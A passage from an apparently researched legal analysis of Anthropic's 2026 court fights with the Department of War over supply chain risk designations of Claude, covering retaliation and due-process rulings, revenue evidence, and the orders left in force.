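This reasoning is very strong against the two posts but less strong against the Section 3252 designation alone. The designation covered only national security systems, where a poisoned model would do the most harm, so its scope roughly matched the danger the government described. To reject it under *Pickering*, a judge has to find that the government was not genuinely concerned about that danger, which again depends on its motive.

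At the hearing, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer. Judge Lin treated the exchange as a warning about where an argument from "trust" could lead. The law on this is fairly clear, even for contractors, since the Supreme Court in *Umbehr* rejected the idea that a government may drop a contractor for any reason it likes.

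Anthropic also argued that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and had punished it for petitioning the government, a right the First Amendment protects separately from speech. The judge did not rule on either argument because she did not need them to reach her decision.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts mostly agreed on the law. Both accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the government's response was serious enough to support a retaliation claim. They stated the burden of proof somewhat differently, but the majority saw no link between the speech and the exclusion, so it would probably have ruled the same way under Judge Lin's test.

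Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit reviewed different actions, which explains much of their disagreement. Judge Lin had to explain why the President would tell every agency to stop using Claude, and why the Secretary would forbid military contractors to buy anything from Anthropic. A dispute over a contract term with one department hardly accounts for those orders. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under Section 4713, which mostly controls what the Department and its contractors may buy for the Department's work. That is much closer to a customer's ordinary choice, and a contract dispute explains it more naturally.

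The difference also affected how much weight each court could give to Hegseth's post. In California, the post was one of the actions Anthropic challenged, so its hostile language was part of the order under review. Judge Lin relied on this to distinguish the Ninth Circuit's decision in the federal employees' union case, where the hostile remarks were in talking points that accompanied the executive order. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic challenged the formal determination of March 3, and the post was background, rather like those talking points.

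But this explanation does not cover the two formal designations, where the courts seem to have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and the Department relied on the same four-page memo for both. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its October petition that the majority had found no evidence of retaliation despite the Department's own words, while Judge Lin had found "direct evidence" of it behind a parallel designation.

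Neither ruling is fully convincing on that narrower disagreement. The majority went too far in seeing no causal connection, because Michael had named the press statements as one of the things that increased the risk. The majority could more safely have said that the Department would have excluded Claude anyway. Judge Lin decided the question of motive on summary judgment, which requires that no reasonable factfinder could side with the government. Two appeals judges have since sided with the government on a closely related decision. They reviewed a different action on a different record, but the government can now cite their opinion as a sign that the question was at least open to dispute.

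Judge Henderson's dissent addressed only the statute, not the First Amendment, and what she has written gives Anthropic little reason to count on her for its speech claim. She was one of the three judges whose April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, named the term Anthropic refused as the "impetus" for the designation. Her dissent also described a company facing punishment for not agreeing to the Secretary's demands. That is a serious complaint about the Department, but it concerns coercion in a negotiation, and Anthropic's speech claim needs something more.

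## Was Anthropic given a fair chance to respond?

Even if Hegseth had acted purely out of fear of sabotage, he would have had to follow certain steps before excluding a supplier. The two supply chain laws and the Department's own rules set some of these steps, and the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking away liberty or property "without due process of law", requires others. Anthropic argued that the Department had skipped steps of both kinds. Judge Lin agreed about the actions before her, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the designation under Section 4713.

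### The steps each law requires

Both laws require internal checks, but Section 4713 also requires the agency to tell the supplier that it is considering an exclusion and, as far as security allows, explain why. The supplier then has 30 days to respond.

| Step | Section 3252 and the Department's rules | Section 4713 | What the Department did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from officials | Consult procurement officials and get a joint recommendation | Get a joint recommendation from the agency's heads of acquisition and information systems | Two senior officials recommended the exclusion on March 3 |
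| Risk assessment | The Under Secretary for Intelligence provides one | The officials review any assessment available to them | Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, approved one on March 2 |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same | Hegseth made both findings on March 3 |
| Notice to Congress | Explain the risk, the alternatives considered and why they would not work | Much the same | Under Section 3252, Hegseth sent six identical letters with no discussion of alternatives |
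| Notice to the supplier | None | Before the finding, unless an urgent interest justifies delay | Anthropic got notice on March 4, after the finding, and the determination itself on March 19 |

Under Section 4713, the head of an agency may "temporarily delay" the notice if he decides that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. He must notify the supplier and let it respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the emergency.

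Hegseth acted before Anthropic could respond, so he needed this exception. In its April brief, Anthropic argued that he did not qualify for it. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) also argued that the Department had not followed Section 4713's process. It added that the Department had effectively debarred Anthropic (banned it from government contracts) without the required procedure.

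### What the Department skipped under Section 3252

Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Judge Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had looked for them. In his March 17 declaration, Michael swore that the Department had considered milder measures, but he named none. Lin concluded that Hegseth had repeated the statute's words without making the reasoned decision it requires. Hegseth's letters to Congress had the same gap. Lin also held that the Department had broken its own regulation by letting Michael write the risk assessment.

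The judge wrote in a heading that Hegseth and the Department "concede they committed procedural errors", but she did not quote the concession or say which errors it covered. She then described their argument that any irregularities were harmless, meaning they made no difference.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a strict test that treats an agency's mistake as harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the decision. The government's lawyers had written that Hegseth was undoubtedly committed to his decision, and no congressional committee had asked for more information. Judge Lin answered that Hegseth might still have changed his mind if he had known more, and that nobody could tell what Congress would have done with a proper explanation.

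Hegseth was unlikely to change his mind, since he had publicly called the decision final before his staff wrote the analysis. An appeals court might also put more of the burden on Anthropic to show that the error did harm, since the Supreme Court held in *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) that a person challenging an agency's decision normally has to show this. But Congress made the search for alternatives a condition of using the power, so an agency that skips the search has left out part of the decision itself.

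### When the Constitution requires a hearing

Section 3252 does not entitle a supplier to any warning, so Anthropic had to rely on the Constitution when it complained that it had received none. It also had to rely on the Constitution for its complaint about the two directives.

A court first asks whether the government has taken away something that the Fifth Amendment protects. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had given shopkeepers a flyer that named a man as an active shoplifter, and the Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation was not enough by itself. Under the "stigma-plus" test, a person must show damage to his reputation plus something more, usually the loss of a legal right.

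In the classic example, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding them to sell alcohol to a particular woman. The Supreme Court held that she should have been told and given a chance to object before the notices went up, because they disgraced her and took away a right that others in town had.

The court then decides how much process the government owes, and when. Judge Lin used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A judge weighs how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding an in-person hearing, partly because he could respond in writing beforehand and get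 a full hearing later.

Due process therefore does not always require anything like a trial. The Department would probably have satisfied it by sending Anthropic the Michael memo and giving the company a few weeks to respond in writing.

### The Hesai decision

Nine days before Judge Lin ruled, the D.C. Circuit applied these rules to another Pentagon blacklist. Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar sensors, which measure distance with light, mostly for cars with driver assistance or self-driving systems. The Department put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024, and Hesai sued. That October the Department withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one, without giving Hesai a chance to answer the reasons and evidence it had added.

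In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia held for a unanimous panel that the Department violated due process by making Hesai's listing final without first showing the company the unclassified evidence and considering its response. The listing hurt Hesai's reputation, and federal law made listed companies ineligible for certain government contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract it wanted, because losing the right to compete was enough.

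The government argued that national security justified acting before giving a warning. Garcia cited earlier cases about the State Department's list of terrorist organizations and replied that the government needed a "particularized" reason why an early warning would do harm. The Pentagon's reason was that companies might hide their ties to foreign governments, for example by moving assets into new firms. But Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was on the list. Garcia contrasted this with a case about a seized yacht, which the owner could have sailed away if warned.

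The government also said that a hearing would have made no difference because Hesai had not identified any evidence it would have submitted. The court refused to assume that, because Hesai could hardly have responded to evidence it had not seen.

Four days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had rejected a stigma-plus claim by DJI, a Chinese drone maker on the same list, though according to Notice & Comment the court ruled for DJI on another ground. DJI had relied only on an alternative version of the test, which asks whether the stigma is so severe that it broadly keeps a company out of its trade. Anthropic might have struggled to show that, because its business kept growing in the spring. But like Hesai, it had the easier argument that the government had taken away its right to compete for contracts.

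### Why Judge Lin thought a warning would have mattered

Judge Lin had already found a likely due process violation in March, in the ruling excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. As a judge in California, she did not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, but *Hesai* gave her a very close precedent in August. She saw "no principled basis" for treating a designation under Section 3252 differently.

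The judge found that Anthropic easily met both parts of the stigma-plus test. The government had officially labeled Anthropic an adversary, and the President had accused it of endangering American lives. The orders also took away its right to seek federal work and to deal with defense contractors. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then her injunction was blocking the orders. It also argued that not every agency had cut Anthropic off before the injunction. She replied that the orders should be judged by what they required agencies to do.

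Applying the *Mathews* balancing test, Judge Lin accepted that both sides had serious interests but decided the issue on the risk of a mistake. She wrote that the Department's fear of interference during an operation rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". The government quickly backed away from that fear in court, which supports her conclusion.

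The risk of a poisoned update would have been harder to resolve by letter, because a company cannot prove that a model it has not built will be safe. But Judge Lin saw no emergency in that risk, since the Department could have declined new versions while it heard Anthropic's side.

The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterward or sue. It also complained that Anthropic should have sent its technical evidence to the Department instead of filing it in court. Judge Lin thought this made little sense, because Anthropic did not learn the Department's reasons until after it had sued.

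She wrote that Anthropic had no notice before the government publicly barred it, which was somewhat generous to the company. Hegseth had warned it of the penalty in his ultimatum of February 24, but he had not called its models unsafe, so Anthropic had no accusation to rebut.

Judge Lin did not hold that every supplier must get a warning under Section 3252, since many targets will be foreign and some cases will be emergencies. For instance, a warning would let a suspected terrorist group move its money before the government could freeze it. She found no such danger in Anthropic's case. The directives gave Anthropic even less chance to respond than the formal designation did, because neither offered it any way to object within the government, even afterward.

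### The request for reconsideration

The formal designations let Anthropic object afterward. The Section 3252 letter gave it 30 days to do so. For the other designation, the Department sent the full determination on March 19, ten days after Anthropic sued. Anthropic asked Hegseth to reconsider while its case went ahead in the D.C. Circuit.

On May 21, two days after oral argument, the judges ordered extra briefs that neither side had asked for. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that both sides filed them shortly after noon on June 4. At about six that evening, Anthropic told the court that it had received Hegseth's answer. He had reaffirmed the designation on June 3, three months after Anthropic first received notice. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained that the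 government should have told it sooner. Both sides agreed that the court could still decide the case.

On June 18 Anthropic filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, against the June 3 decision. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, calls it "protective", meaning Anthropic filed it as a precaution. A company that asks an agency to reconsider sometimes has to wait for the answer before a court will hear its case, and a new decision can make a challenge to the old one pointless. Anthropic challenged both decisions so that it wouldn't lose its case for having challenged the wrong one.

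The court joined the two petitions on June 24 with the government's consent. It also ordered three more briefs, which the parties filed in July and August. Judge Henderson would have refused the additional briefing.

### Why the D.C. Circuit found the process adequate

The majority found that the Department did enough after the exclusion to give Anthropic a fair chance to respond. Judge Katsas wrote in the opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists, that the Department had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company "a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion". The majority also found that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 law, so it accepted that he could exclude Anthropic first and hear its response later.

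The law does allow that in an emergency, and the country was at war with Iran when Hegseth acted. The Department also had a reason to hurry, even though it was going to keep using Claude for months, because Claude would have become harder to remove as contractors built it into more military systems.

But the Department's timetable makes the emergency look doubtful. Bot Mutiny reports that the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" but allowed up to 180 days. Hegseth had been threatening the designation since February 24. He could have sent Anthropic the Michael memo on March 2, waited 30 days for an answer, and still finished removing Claude by the same date. "Promptly" also describes the notice better than the reasons, since Anthropic waited another 15 days for a determination that Hegseth had already signed.

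*Hesai* is another problem for the majority, because a D.C. Circuit panel has to follow the court's earlier decisions. On August 19, the day after *Hesai* came out, Anthropic sent the judges a letter about a new ruling, almost certainly *Hesai*. The government answered a week later. But the cases differ. The law behind the Chinese military list contains no procedure for hearing a company, while Section 4713 has one, with an exception for emergencies. Hesai also never got the kind of second decision that Anthropic received in June.

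These differences help the government, but they do not fully resolve the problem *Hesai* poses for it. Congress cannot authorize less process than the Constitution requires, and the court had said that a company should normally be able to respond before a designation becomes final. Responding afterward is not equivalent, because the company must ask a Secretary to reverse a decision he has publicly announced, while it is already losing business from the exclusion. The government would need to show that waiting for Anthropic's response would have caused a specific harm.

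Judge Henderson concluded that Section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. On that reading, the exclusion would have been unlawful even with better notice, so she did not need to decide whether the Department had given Anthropic a fair hearing.

The value of a hearing also depends on the definition of a supply chain risk. Under Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252, Anthropic could have used a hearing to show that the Department had misunderstood its technology, but it could have explained its good intentions and still lost under the majority's reading of Section 4713.

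This makes the process less useful against the danger Anthropic stressed in October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its petition for rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company punished for refusing does not dispute that it refused, so it needs a limit on the Secretary's power more than 30 days to write to him.

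Anthropic might gain little in the D.C. Circuit even if it wins on due process. In *Hesai*, the court left the company on the list while the Department went back to give it a proper hearing.

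## How much money was at stake and how courts weighed it

Anthropic told both courts that its case was urgent. A hearing would help the company less if customers left while it waited. On March 10, the day after it sued, its lawyers asked Judge Lin to act quickly because it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

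Three Anthropic executives gave the figures in sworn declarations: chief financial officer Krishna Rao, chief commercial officer Paul Smith, and head of public sector Ramasamy. They knew the company's finances but also had an obvious interest in making the losses look large.

### What Rao forecast

Rao's team estimated how much revenue Anthropic would lose depending on how its customers understood the government's orders. In his March declaration, Rao said "hundreds of millions" of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk if customers thought the orders only prohibited using Claude in work for the Department. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes the declaration at length.

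Other customers might think that doing any business with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts. Rao expected this mostly from defense contractors and others who depend on the Department financially, and estimated that it could reduce revenue from them by "50–100 percent". After adjusting for how likely each customer was to take this broader view, he concluded that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue across its whole business.

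The 50 to 100 percent figure applies only to customers who depend on the Department, and Judge Lin quoted it without saying how much those customers spend. The "multiple billions" figure depends on Rao's guesses about how frightened each customer would be, and his team had no earlier case to check those guesses against.

Most of the forecast loss therefore came from customers who might do more than the formal designations required. That caution was reasonable while Hegseth's order to military contractors stood. On the weekend after the posts, a major investor also told Rao that the Department had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude.

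### Three kinds of loss

The Department's contracts were the smallest part of the money at stake. Ramasamy expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (what continuing contracts bring in over a year) from existing and expected Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's total revenue was running at more than $9 billion a year by January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, so that loss would be less than 2 percent of the total.

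Business with the whole public sector was larger, and Ramasamy had expected it to bring in more than half a billion dollars a year in 2026. Its annual recurring revenue had quadrupled between December and the end of January, and Anthropic projected that it would reach billions within five years. Half a billion dollars was still under 6 percent of what the whole company was already earning in January.

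Anthropic also lost business from companies that use Claude in government work. Three contractors ended their contracts with Anthropic or received government instructions to do so, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Another partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Smith said the switch eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue. Neither formal designation covered that agency, so the President's order is the more likely explanation.

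Anthropic also reported losses among customers with no obvious connection to the military. Smith said the dispute had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions over deals worth a combined $180 million or so. One customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, saying the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more. Other potential partners demanded the right to cancel at any time.

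| Kind of loss | What the executives reported or forecast in March | What would have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The Department's own contracts | More than $150 million a year | Any decision by the Department to stop buying Claude, including a lawful one |
| Purchases by contractors | Hundreds of millions in 2026 if customers dropped Claude only from Department work; 50 to 100 percent of revenue from Department-dependent customers if they cut ties completely | The formal designations for Department work, and the two posts for the rest |
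| Damage to reputation | About $180 million in disrupted deals, a paused $15 million contract and another cut by $5 million | The "supply chain risk" label and the attacks in the posts |

These amounts don't add up to Rao's total, because some overlap and some are annual while others cover a whole contract. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the Department's own contracts were at most about a thirteenth of the total. Anthropic also had the least right to complain about losing those contracts, since it had conceded that the Department could stop buying from it.

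Some of the evidence of harm to Anthropic's reputation is thin. More than one hundred business customers contacted the company expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", but those customers may still stay. Accounts of the $180 million in deals also differ. Smith described disrupted negotiations, which can recover, while Judge Lin, apparently referring to the same deals, wrote that three deals worth more than $180 million had fallen apart just before closing.

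Rao was also worried about losing investors. He said that Anthropic had earned over $5 billion since it began selling its products but had needed more than $60 billion from outside investors. He feared that losing customers would drive investors away, and that difficulty raising money would then drive away more customers. If that happened, Anthropic might be unable to train its next models, and the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse". However, the investors he cited as examples were worried but had not withdrawn.

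### Why lost revenue counted as irreparable

Both courts had to decide whether Anthropic would suffer "irreparable harm" while it waited for a judgment. Lost revenue usually does not qualify, because a company that wins its case can collect the money later.

Anthropic could not expect the government to compensate it for its losses. People can sue the United States for money only where Congress has allowed it, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not provide damages for lost sales. In California, the government did not contest that Anthropic would be unable to recover its losses. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that the losses were irreparable because Anthropic could not recover them.

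Besides irreparable harm, a judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction or a stay considers how likely the company is to win, how much the order would hurt the other side, and what the public interest requires. When the other side is the government, courts treat the last two questions as one. This weighing, often called the balance of interests or of equities, led the two courts to opposite results.

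### The injunction of March 26

Judge Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on most of its claims. Under the Ninth Circuit precedents she followed, violating someone's constitutional rights is itself an irreparable harm, so Anthropic did not have to prove that the government had silenced it, or even that it had lost a particular sale.

Judge Lin also relied on the financial evidence. She called it "concrete" and "non-speculative", which describes the contracts customers had already canceled better than it describes Rao's forecast. One amicus brief had called the government's measures "attempted corporate murder". She wrote that they might not be murder but would "cripple" Anthropic.

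That word is too strong for the two formal designations alone, which by Rao's estimate put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. It is much more plausible for the order to military contractors. Amazon and Google both sell to the Department and provide the computing Anthropic needs to train and run Claude. If they had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic would have lost that computing as well as customers.

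The government replied that it did not intend to enforce that part of the post. Its lawyer told Judge Lin at the March 24 hearing that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When she asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer said, "I don't know." But the government still opposed a court order against enforcing it, so she concluded that the danger was real.

On its side of the balance, the government cited one specific harm, the risk that a hostile company would sabotage an AI model in a national security system. Courts take such concerns seriously. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which set out the test Judge Lin applied, the Supreme Court removed limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, even though the sonar might harm whales.

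Judge Lin answered that the feared sabotage was no reason to refuse the injunction, because the injunction did not require the government to keep Claude on its national security systems. In her view, the military's needs might even support the injunction. She cited a brief by former military leaders, who warned that the government's measures would "materially detract from military readiness and operational safety".

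The government also asked Judge Lin to make Anthropic post a bond, which is money a plaintiff puts up in case the court later decides the injunction was a mistake. It said the injunction might force agencies to spend money on uses of Claude they did not want. She pointed out that the injunction did not require anyone to buy anything, and set the bond at $100. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could ask an appeals court to block it. The government appealed on April 2 but never made that emergency request.

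### The refusal of April 8

Six days later, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the designation under Section 4713. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and declined to say who was likely to win. Judge Henderson, who later dissented, joined the order.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they described its interests as "primarily financial" and, for the time being, treated its constitutional claims as claims about revenue. They thought an early hearing would help Anthropic only by protecting valuable contracts, and that retaliation was costing the company money without stopping it from speaking.

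This is hard to reconcile with *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), in which employees of an Illinois sheriff faced losing their jobs because they did not belong to his political party. A job is also a financial interest, but the Supreme Court's lead opinion treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable. The D.C. Circuit might answer that Anthropic first had to show that it was probably the victim of retaliation, a question the judges had chosen not to address yet.

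They also doubted that the financial harm was very large, quoting Amodei's public statement of March 5 that the "vast majority" of customers would be "unaffected" by the designation. On March 9, Rao had sworn that the company might lose billions. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was explaining what the designation legally covered, while Rao was predicting what nervous customers would do.

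The judges even saw signs that Anthropic had profited from the dispute. Amodei had told his staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude was now second in the app store. The judges also quoted the trade publication Digiday, which suggested that the $200 million Pentagon agreement Anthropic had risked might prove to be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". At $20 a month, a common price for a chatbot subscription, about 625,000 new subscribers would replace the $150 million a year that Ramasamy expected to lose from the Department. But they would not replace the defense contractors or reassure a bank that was worried about its own government business.

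The judges weighed the risk of financial harm to Anthropic against the needs of a military at war. They wrote that a stay would make the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". They noted that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates, that the two had disagreed about the use of Claude in military operations, and that Amodei had accused the Department of lying. They concluded that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" did not justify interfering with how the Department obtains AI during a conflict.

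Describing the harm as contained was fair for the decision the judges were reviewing. Section 4713 covered only work for the Department, and Rao's lower estimate of hundreds of millions was based on the same scope. Judge Lin's injunction was already blocking the President's order and the boycott, which threatened the larger losses. The D.C. Circuit did not mention her injunction, but because of it, Anthropic risked much less from the refusal of a stay than it would have in early March.

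The judges' account of the military's interest is less convincing. Suspending the designation would not have forced the Department to buy anything from Anthropic, since it could still have canceled its own contracts in the ordinary way. It also planned to keep using Claude for months, whether or not there was a war. The stronger argument is that without the designation, the Department would have had more difficulty keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for it. The judges mentioned contractors but did not explain how much of the danger came from them.

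Much of the disagreement comes from the order in which the courts considered the questions. Judge Lin first decided that the government had probably broken the law, and so saw little public interest in letting it continue. The D.C. Circuit weighed Anthropic's revenue against the government's needs in a war without first deciding whether the government had broken the law, and predictably favored the government. But it agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and was likely to be harmed in the meantime.

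### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's business then grew. The Next Web reported that the company raised $65 billion in late spring at a $965 billion valuation and told investors that its revenue would be running at more than $50 billion a year by the end of July.

The government cited this growth in its summary judgment briefs. It argued that Anthropic did not need a permanent injunction because its valuation had risen, it "continues to speak freely" and it still had its federal contracts. The last point is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's statement in April that the Department had canceled its contracts with Anthropic. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that these facts reflected the injunction she had already issued. She saw no sign that Anthropic would avoid the harm if she lifted it.

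Her answer is right about the boycott and the President's order, which were in effect for only about five weeks, so later growth cannot show what either would have done to the company over a full year. But her injunction did not cover the designation under Section 4713, which stayed in force throughout. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Anthropic was therefore losing most of the Department's business while its total revenue grew several times over, as one would expect from the March figures.

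Judge Lin was less careful with the forecast itself. Rao had originally said the size of the loss would depend on how customers reacted. In August, Lin wrote that if the measures returned, revenue from defense contractors and similar clients "would decline" by 50 to 100 percent, and 2026 revenue by billions. She was entitled to accept Anthropic's estimate because the government had offered no competing one, but she presented the worse end of a range as a prediction.

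She also refused to delay her permanent injunction by a week, noting that the government had complied with the earlier one for five months without identifying any harm. That is good evidence that the injunction was not dangerous. However, the government had no harm to identify partly because the other designation still let the Department keep Claude out of its work throughout.

### The filing to go public

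Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing shows $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In March, Rao had put the company's revenue to date at just over $5 billion, so most of the $16.3 billion must have come in after the designation.

The huge loss has little to do with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with its share price, and accounting rules made it record that rise as a loss. The loss therefore resulted from investors' enthusiasm, the opposite of what Rao had feared. In the first half of the year, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

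Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is unlikely to be the cause, since it came only five days before the quarter ended. Anthropic had also been fighting the government over export controls since June, so even a clear loss of customers would be hard to attribute to the designation.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protections in their contracts, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) had described similar warnings at the beginning of October. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and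 the risks fill about 94 pages of the filing. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely or how large the losses are. But they match what Smith had described in March, when some customers were already asking for the right to cancel.

Rao's fears about financing proved less accurate. He had worried that the companies providing Anthropic's computing under long-term arrangements would stop trusting it to pay. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. By then Anthropic had raised $141 billion, up from the at least $60 billion that Rao reported in March, and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

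Anthropic's investors agreed to put in new money at a $965 billion valuation in late spring, while the designation under Section 4713 was in force, so they evidently thought the company could withstand it. But Judge Lin's injunction was blocking the boycott at the time, so the valuation doesn't show what they would have paid without the injunction. It also doesn't show how much the dispute had already cost the company, because one percent of the valuation is $9.65 billion and a loss of a few billion dollars in sales could easily go unnoticed.

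## What the two judgments leave in force

Judge Lin's judgment of August 27 and the D.C. Circuit's judgment of September 25 together make the rules for Anthropic's customers fairly clear. Anthropic may sell Claude to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for their own business. The Department of War may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work that contractors do for it.

### What each court ordered

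| Government action | Court and law | Decision | Order | In force now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Directive | California: First and Fifth Amendments | Unlawful, although Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had no power to issue it | Declared it unlawful and permanently barred agencies from carrying it out | No, for the agencies that had acted on it |
| Orders by eight civilian agencies to drop Claude | California: both amendments and Section 558 | Unlawful | Canceled the orders | No |
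| Temporary steps by five other agencies | California: both amendments and Section 558 | Unlawful under the amendments, but not under Section 558 | Barred the agencies from carrying out the President's order | No |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | California: both amendments and the Administrative Procedure Act | Unlawful | Canceled the ban and barred the Department from enforcing it | No |
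| Designation under Section 3252 | California: both amendments, the Administrative Procedure Act and Section 3252 | Unlawful | Canceled it and sent the matter back to the Department | No |
| Designation under Section 4713 | D.C. Circuit: Section 4713 and both amendments | Lawful, by two votes to one | Denied both of Anthropic's petitions | Yes |

Judge Lin's orders, issued separately from her reasons, "vacated, set aside, and remanded" the Section 3252 designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This canceled the designation but let the Department consider the question again. To designate Anthropic again, Hegseth would need evidence that the company fits the older law's definition. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the Department also remains free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier.

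The government had asked Judge Lin for a milder order that would send the designation and the Hegseth Directive back for correction but leave them in force in the meantime. Courts sometimes do this when canceling a decision would cause serious damage. In a 2012 environmental case, for example, the Ninth Circuit left a flawed decision in place because canceling it might have led to blackouts. Judge Lin saw no comparable danger here after her earlier injunction had been in place for five months. She also distinguished the *Hesai* case, in which the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors, because correcting the procedure here could not give Hegseth the power to order a boycott.

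The government also argued that the judge did not need to issue an injunction if she canceled the designation. She replied in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that canceling it would not affect the Presidential Directive. Agencies could start following that directive again or retaliate in some new way, and the government had refused to agree to a ban on doing so.

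One gap in her injunction involves the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which controls the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government argued that no court may interfere with the agency's decisions in that role, and Anthropic did not respond to that argument. The injunction therefore does not cover those decisions, so the agency could perhaps still keep Claude out of the two companies.

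Another gap concerns agencies that Anthropic did not sue, including the Departments of Agriculture and Justice. An injunction normally binds only the parties and those who act together with them, so the Agriculture Department might still be able to cite Trump's post as a reason to refuse Claude. It would risk another lawsuit, in which Anthropic could rely on Judge Lin's reasoning.

### Why both judgments can stand

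Neither court could have canceled the designation the other reviewed. Only the D.C. Circuit may hear challenges under Section 4713, and it had no challenge to the Section 3252 designation before it. The Department needs only one valid legal basis to exclude a supplier, and it still has one.

The orders came close to overlapping. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in March, barred the Department from any action to "further the purposes of" the Hegseth Directive. One of those purposes was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the order, read literally, might have covered the Section 4713 designation too. But it also preserved any lawful action open to the Department on February 27, and the D.C. Circuit has since held that designation lawful.

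The two courts disagree about motive. Judge Lin gave Anthropic's speech as the reason for the Department's action, and the D.C. Circuit majority gave the company's refusal of the contract term. It is hard to believe both accounts, because Hegseth signed the two designations together and based them on the same memo. Still, officials have to obey a court's orders, not its reasoning, and neither court has ordered the Department to do something the other forbids. The orders would have conflicted if Judge Lin had told the Department to let Claude back into its systems, but she did not.

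### A company that supplies the Navy

A hypothetical company builds a submarine-tracking system for the Navy. The system uses Claude to summarize sensor reports, and the company also uses Claude to keep its own accounts.

If Judge Lin's judgment were the only one, the company could do both. The Navy could still decline to buy a system that contains Claude, as any customer could, but it could not rely on the Section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban.

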